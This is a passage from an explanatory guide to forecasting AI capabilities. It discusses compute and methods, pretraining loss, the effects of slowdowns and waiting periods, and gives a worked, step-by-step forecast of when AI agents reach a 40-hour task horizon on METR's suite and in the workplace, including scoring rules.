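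$$0.168\times\ln(4.5\times 6)\approx 0.55$$

If chip factories or investors could support only a doubling of compute each year, the gain would be $0.168\times\ln(2\times 6)$, or 0.42, about three-quarters of the earlier pace. Companies plan chip factories and data centers years ahead, so forecasters can use inputs to predict a slowdown before it appears in any test score.

Forecasting from inputs such as compute works only if the inputs are known and explain the results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on past data. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted a general measure of ability. The method they chose used release date rather than compute to predict the ratings people give to models' answers, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores.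 It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, but the actual score was 80.9%.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These facts make compute an even less reliable guide to capability.

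Suppose outsiders had overestimated a model's training compute fivefold (Anthropic gave no such factor). They would have attributed $0.168\times\ln 5$, or 0.27 units, of capability to chips when it came from better methods. That is about 11 months of progress in methods at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. In the extreme case that frontier training compute hadn't grown at all, methods would account for the entire 0.55 units a year, and their efficiency would have improved 27-fold a year instead of sixfold.

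Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to pace AI development by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The loss mostly misses what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

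| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is far behind o3. A forecast based on pretraining alone would have put these models in the wrong order.

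Compute still matters, because researchers need chips to find better methods, and a company can use far more compute on experiments than on the final training run. Anthropic's disclosure covers only one company, and other companies rarely publish such figures. But a forecaster can no longer assume that a capability won't appear until a training run reaches a certain size. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research on methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

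### Policy as a branch

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Someone who thinks a slowdown is possible has to include it as a separate scenario. Suppose AI that can automate all white-collar work has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a serious slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall probability of arrival before 2028 is $0.7\times 50\%+0.3\times 10\%$, or 38%.

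Some slowdowns are not serious in this sense. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The postponement affects only one training run, and research continues on methods for later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, which might slow the company further.

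Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model. They bar a company from using a new AI model to improve later ones until a set time has passed. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model separately and looked at superintelligence, so the table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
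| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Holding back each new model for 60 days can delay progress by more than 60 days, because the wait recurs and each late model also delays the research it would have sped up. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI contributes less to research than METR thinks, holding back a new model would delay progress by less.

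Much stronger measures would change a forecast completely. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The frontier includes the best systems of any country, so a scenario in which American companies slow down also depends on what Chinese companies would do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. On this analysis, limits on American companies would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. A forecaster who expects such limits should therefore move the date later for the frontier as a whole, not just for American models.

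## A worked forecast that combines the evidence

This section forecasts when a leading AI system will complete software tasks that take a person 40 hours, about a working week, with 80% success. We use 80% because METR estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could already complete tasks of about that length 50% of the time. We forecast first for METR's test suite and then for work inside an AI company.

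### Step 1: Specify the two events

| | Test suite | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | METR's software, machine-learning and security tasks | Research and engineering work that an AI company's staff hand to agents |
| Success rate | An 80% horizon of at least 40 hours | The same |
| Harness | The best one METR tries | Whatever the staff use |
| Budget | METR's limit, if it isn't holding the model back | Whatever the company allows |
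| Environment | Clear instructions, no user | Real requests and existing code, with no human help during the task |
| Who verifies success | METR's scoring program and its reviewers | The staff who will use the result |
| Date | The model's public release | The month in which the agents did the work |

### Step 2: Write the formula

Suppose the best system has a horizon of $H_0$ today. After $t$ months, its horizon $H$ is

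$$\log_2 H=\log_2 H_0+\frac{t}{d}+g-e$$

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit is one doubling, so effects that multiply the horizon can simply be added. To find when the horizon reaches a target $H^*$, solve for $t$:

$$t=d\left(\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}-g+e\right)$$

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| $H_0$ | Present horizon at the stated success rate | The latest repeated tests |
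| $d$ | Doubling time in months | Trends in repeated tests, adjusted for scenarios |
| $g$ | Doublings gained from a better harness or a larger budget | Experiments that keep the model fixed |
| $e$ | Doublings lost in a harder environment | Records of agents at work |

A forecaster can easily count the same effect twice. METR's past horizons already include some improvement in harnesses and budgets, so $g$ should contain only gains beyond that. Likewise, a measured workplace gap already includes the effect of reviewers' stricter standards, so the forecaster shouldn't subtract for them again.

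### Step 3: Work out the trend

The formula for the 80% horizon extends to any success rate $p$, as a research note by METR (2026) shows. With $\beta$ as the slope of the success curve,

$$\log_2 h_p=\log_2 h_{50}-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the slope is 0.6, METR's 40 hours at 50% success correspond to 8 hours at 80% success. The figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* imply a similar 9 hours. Both 80% figures rely on METR's older measurements, so the 8 hours is an estimate.

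From 8 to 40 hours is $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 doublings. The table shows how much the answer depends on the success rate.

| Success rate | Present horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 hours | 2.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 3.2 hours | 3.7 | 13 | 26 |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | 4.9 | 18 | 34 |

METR's trend line uses release dates, so the forecast starts in mid-September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. From there, the trend alone reaches 40 hours at 80% success in May 2027 at the faster pace and in January 2028 at the slower one.

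If the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered affects all tasks equally, METR's future estimates would contain it too. It would therefore not change the date when METR reports 40 hours, but it would change how much work those 40 hours represent.

### Step 4: Add gains from harness and budget

A better harness raises the log-odds of success. Dividing that gain by the slope converts it into doublings:

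$$g=\frac{\Delta\ell}{\beta}$$

Suppose a new harness raises a score from 50% to 58%. The gain is 0.32 in log-odds, or 0.54 doublings, which is about 2 months of progress at the faster pace. A rise from 77% to 93% is a gain of 1.38, or 2.3 doublings, which is about 8 months. The second gain is twice as large as the first in percentage points but about four times as large in months.

Gains from a larger token budget sometimes don't need the conversion. AISI found a sevenfold longer horizon at its higher token limit, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 10 months of progress. That gain applies only if the forecaster's starting horizon was measured at the lower limit.

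The conversion is risky when the score comes from one test and the slope from another. The same gain of 0.32 is half a doubling at METR's slope of 0.6, 0.7 doublings at the slope of 0.46 in OpenAI's October records, and four doublings at the slope of 0.08 that Mertens and colleagues found for office work. The slope also depends on the fitting method, even for one set of tasks. Until March 2026, METR fitted its curves with an unintended penalty term, which affected both the horizons and the slopes.

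The evidence favors using one slope for all systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Their evidence covers only METR's suite, so a forecaster should measure a harness gain on tasks like those in the forecast.

For this forecast, $g$ is 0.3 doublings, or about a month. Established harnesses usually produce similar scores on familiar software tasks, and METR already chooses among several, so $g$ is small. It is above zero to allow for an occasional larger gain.

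### Step 5: Subtract the loss from the environment

For the test suite, $e$ is zero because METR measured the starting horizon in the same environment. It is still uncertain because difficulty may rise faster or slower with human time on longer tasks.

For the workplace, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings ($\log_2 33$). If the gap stays constant, it adds about 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. With the 2.3 doublings from the trend included, the workplace event is about 26 months away at the faster pace, in late 2028, and 51 months away at the slower, in late 2030.

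Part of the gap may exist because METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer. If a newcomer needs ten times as long as OpenAI's own researchers, the rest of the gap is only 1.7 doublings, or 6 months at the faster pace. But the 40 hours would then be a newcomer's hours too, so the forecast would be about much smaller pieces of work.

The assumption of a constant gap is doubtful, because the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's records doubled only about every 19 months. That horizon may keep lagging if progress has sped up mainly in work that a computer can check, as Epoch AI's results suggest.

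A widening gap has the same effect in the formula as a longer doubling time, so the workplace forecast can use workplace doubling times directly. They vary enormously, even within OpenAI's data:

- *Extend the 80% horizon.* It has 7.2 doublings to go, from 16 minutes to 40 hours. At 19 months each, it arrives in early 2038.
- *Extend the log-odds.* The line through OpenAI's October success rates implies that agents complete about 13% of 40-hour tasks. Reaching 80% takes a gain of 3.3 in log-odds. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, agents gained 0.18 a month, and at that rate they would get there in 18 months, in April 2028.

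Both calculations use the same four success rates. The first assumes that the success curve keeps getting flatter, and the second assumes that it stops flattening. Seven months of data can't show which is right, and both calculations extend the curve far beyond the task lengths it was drawn from.

### Step 6: Turn the ranges into a distribution

A simple simulation combines these uncertainties. It draws the number of doublings needed from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in this table. About two-thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

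| | Test suite | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from the starting horizon to 40 hours | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 2.3 ± 0.8 |
| Minus gains from harness and budget | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Plus loss from the environment | 0 ± 0.4 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Total | 2.0 ± 1.0 | 7.0 ± 1.5 |

The standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A standard deviation of 0.8 doublings gives a 95% probability that the starting horizon is within a factor of three of 8 hours. This range is narrower than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 because the November suite has longer tasks. Lee gives METR's interval as 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12.

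The doubling time comes from a short list with weights:

| Doubling time | Basis | Weight, test suite | Weight, workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | AI speeds up research further, or workplace log-odds keep rising steadily | 15% | 10% |
| 3.6 months | METR's November estimate | 40% | 25% |
| 4.2 months | The 129 days that Malo and colleagues fitted to models since 2023 | 25% | |
| 5 months | OpenAI's 50% workplace horizon | | 25% |
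| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 20% | 20% |
| 19 months | OpenAI's 80% workplace horizon | | 20% |

The weights are judgments. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress, which gives the fastest row some support. The seven-month row covers the possibility, argued in *METR Time Horizons*, that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of the computing power. No row includes a serious deliberate slowdown.

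To run the simulation in a spreadsheet, draw a number of doublings and a doubling time, multiply them to get $t$, and repeat 10,000 times. The share of draws that arrive by each date settles close to these values:

| By the end of | Test suite | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 39% | under 1% |
| June 2027 | 64% | under 1% |
| December 2027 | 90% | 4% |
| December 2028 | 99% | 31% |
| December 2029 | over 99% | 57% |
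| December 2031 | over 99% | 78% |

The median date is early May 2027 for the test suite and September 2029 for the workplace. The simulation also gives about a 10% chance that a model released by early December 2026 would pass on the test suite.

### Step 7: Compare with a base rate

The 2.3 doublings are a fivefold rise. The table shows how long METR's record horizon took to reach at least five times the horizon of each of four leading models released in 2025. It leaves out older models, such as GPT-4, because horizons have grown faster since 2024.

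| Starting model | First measured model with at least five times its 50% horizon | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 |

One of the four took less than nine and a half months, the time from GPT-6 Astra's release to the end of June 2027. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 2/6, or 33%, chance by then, about half the simulated 64%. All four took 13 months or less, so the rule gives 5/6, or 83%, by the end of 2027, close to the simulated 90%.

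The cases overlap, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would. But they include a delay that the formula leaves out, because a trend line rises every day and the frontier moves only when a company releases a better model and METR measures it. METR skips some releases, so an unmeasured model may have passed GPT-5's mark before GPT-6 Astra did. The final probabilities for the test suite are a simple average of the two methods, about 50% by June 2027 and 87% by December 2027.

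No workplace record is long enough for a similar count, but the delay between benchmark and workplace results gives a rough check. METR's 80% horizon passed 13 minutes around March 2025 and 16 minutes around the start of April. OpenAI's agents reached those levels in March and October 2026, about 12 and 18 months later. If the delay stayed at 18 months, the workplace event would come in November 2028, 18 months after the benchmark median of May 2027. The simulated median is ten months later than that because the delay has been growing.

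### Step 8: Find the observation that matters most

The forecast for the test suite depends slightly more on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait ranges from about 1 month if the starting horizon is tripled to 13 months if it is cut to a third. Changing the doubling time from 2.5 months to 7 lengthens the wait from 5 months to 14. METR could narrow the first range by timing more people on long tasks, since most of its times for those tasks are estimates.

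The workplace forecast depends most on the doubling time. Seven doublings take 18 months at the fastest pace in the table and 11 years at the slowest. The most useful new observation would therefore be another set of workplace success rates by task length, measured with the same method.

Suppose OpenAI publishes such figures for April 2027. A forecaster can compare the 80% horizon they imply with the horizon expected under each doubling time. Starting from 16 minutes in October, the horizon would reach 51 minutes with a 3.6-month doubling time, 37 minutes with a 5-month doubling time, and 20 minutes with a 19-month doubling time. The forecaster then multiplies the weight on each doubling time by how likely the observed horizon is under it, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

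With a measurement error of half a doubling, a result of 50 minutes raises the chance of the workplace event by the end of 2029 from 57% to 80%, and a result of 20 minutes lowers it to 18%. No plausible single result from METR's own suite would move this forecast as far, because the suite doesn't measure whether workplace agents are keeping up.

### Step 9: Score the forecast

The forecaster should write down the scoring rules before anyone knows the outcome. For the test suite, the forecaster scores the forecast against METR's published 80% horizon for any model that was public by the deadline, provided METR publishes the figure within six months of the deadline.

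That rule needs a fallback, because Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. At METR's slope, a system with an 80% horizon of 40 hours has a 50% horizon of 200 hours, and METR may have too few tasks that long to fit a curve. The fallback is to count successes on tasks that take people about 40 hours.

The count must include many tasks, because with only 30, a system whose true success rate is 70% would reach 80% by luck about 16% of the time. With 100 tasks, that chance falls to 2%, but having a human attempt each task once would take 4,000 hours in total.

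If METR replaces the suite again, models measured on both versions can link the two. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, however, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. If neither a link nor a direct count is possible, the forecast is void, to avoid a later dispute about what it meant.

A company would have to do more to settle the workplace event. Malo and colleagues describe a test for software that customers build themselves, and the same design fits here. Staff set the task and the standard for accepting the result before the agent starts, then record the cost of the model, human time, checking and later maintenance. The company should pick tasks at random from real requests, because staff who choose which ones to hand over can change the success rate.

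Two standard scores apply to yes-or-no forecasts, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is $-\ln$ of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Forecasters expect their best score on both when they report the probability they believe.

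The 3.6-month pace alone gives the test-suite event a 74% chance by June 2027, and the seven-month pace alone gives it 26%. If the event happens by then, these forecasts get Brier scores of 0.07 and 0.55, and if it doesn't, the scores swap. The combined forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For the end of 2027, the combined forecast is 87% and the seven-month pace gives 58%. The combined forecast does better if the event has happened by then, scoring 0.02 against 0.18, and worse if it hasn't, scoring 0.76 against 0.34.

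Two or three outcomes are too few to distinguish skill from luck, so the forecaster should also record predictions for intermediate results. For example, the 3.6-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 25 hours on METR's suite by mid-March 2027, and the seven-month doubling time gives 14 hours. After each new result, the forecaster updates the starting horizon and the weights on the doubling times, and keeps the old forecast with its date. Only the forecast made before a result is scored against it.
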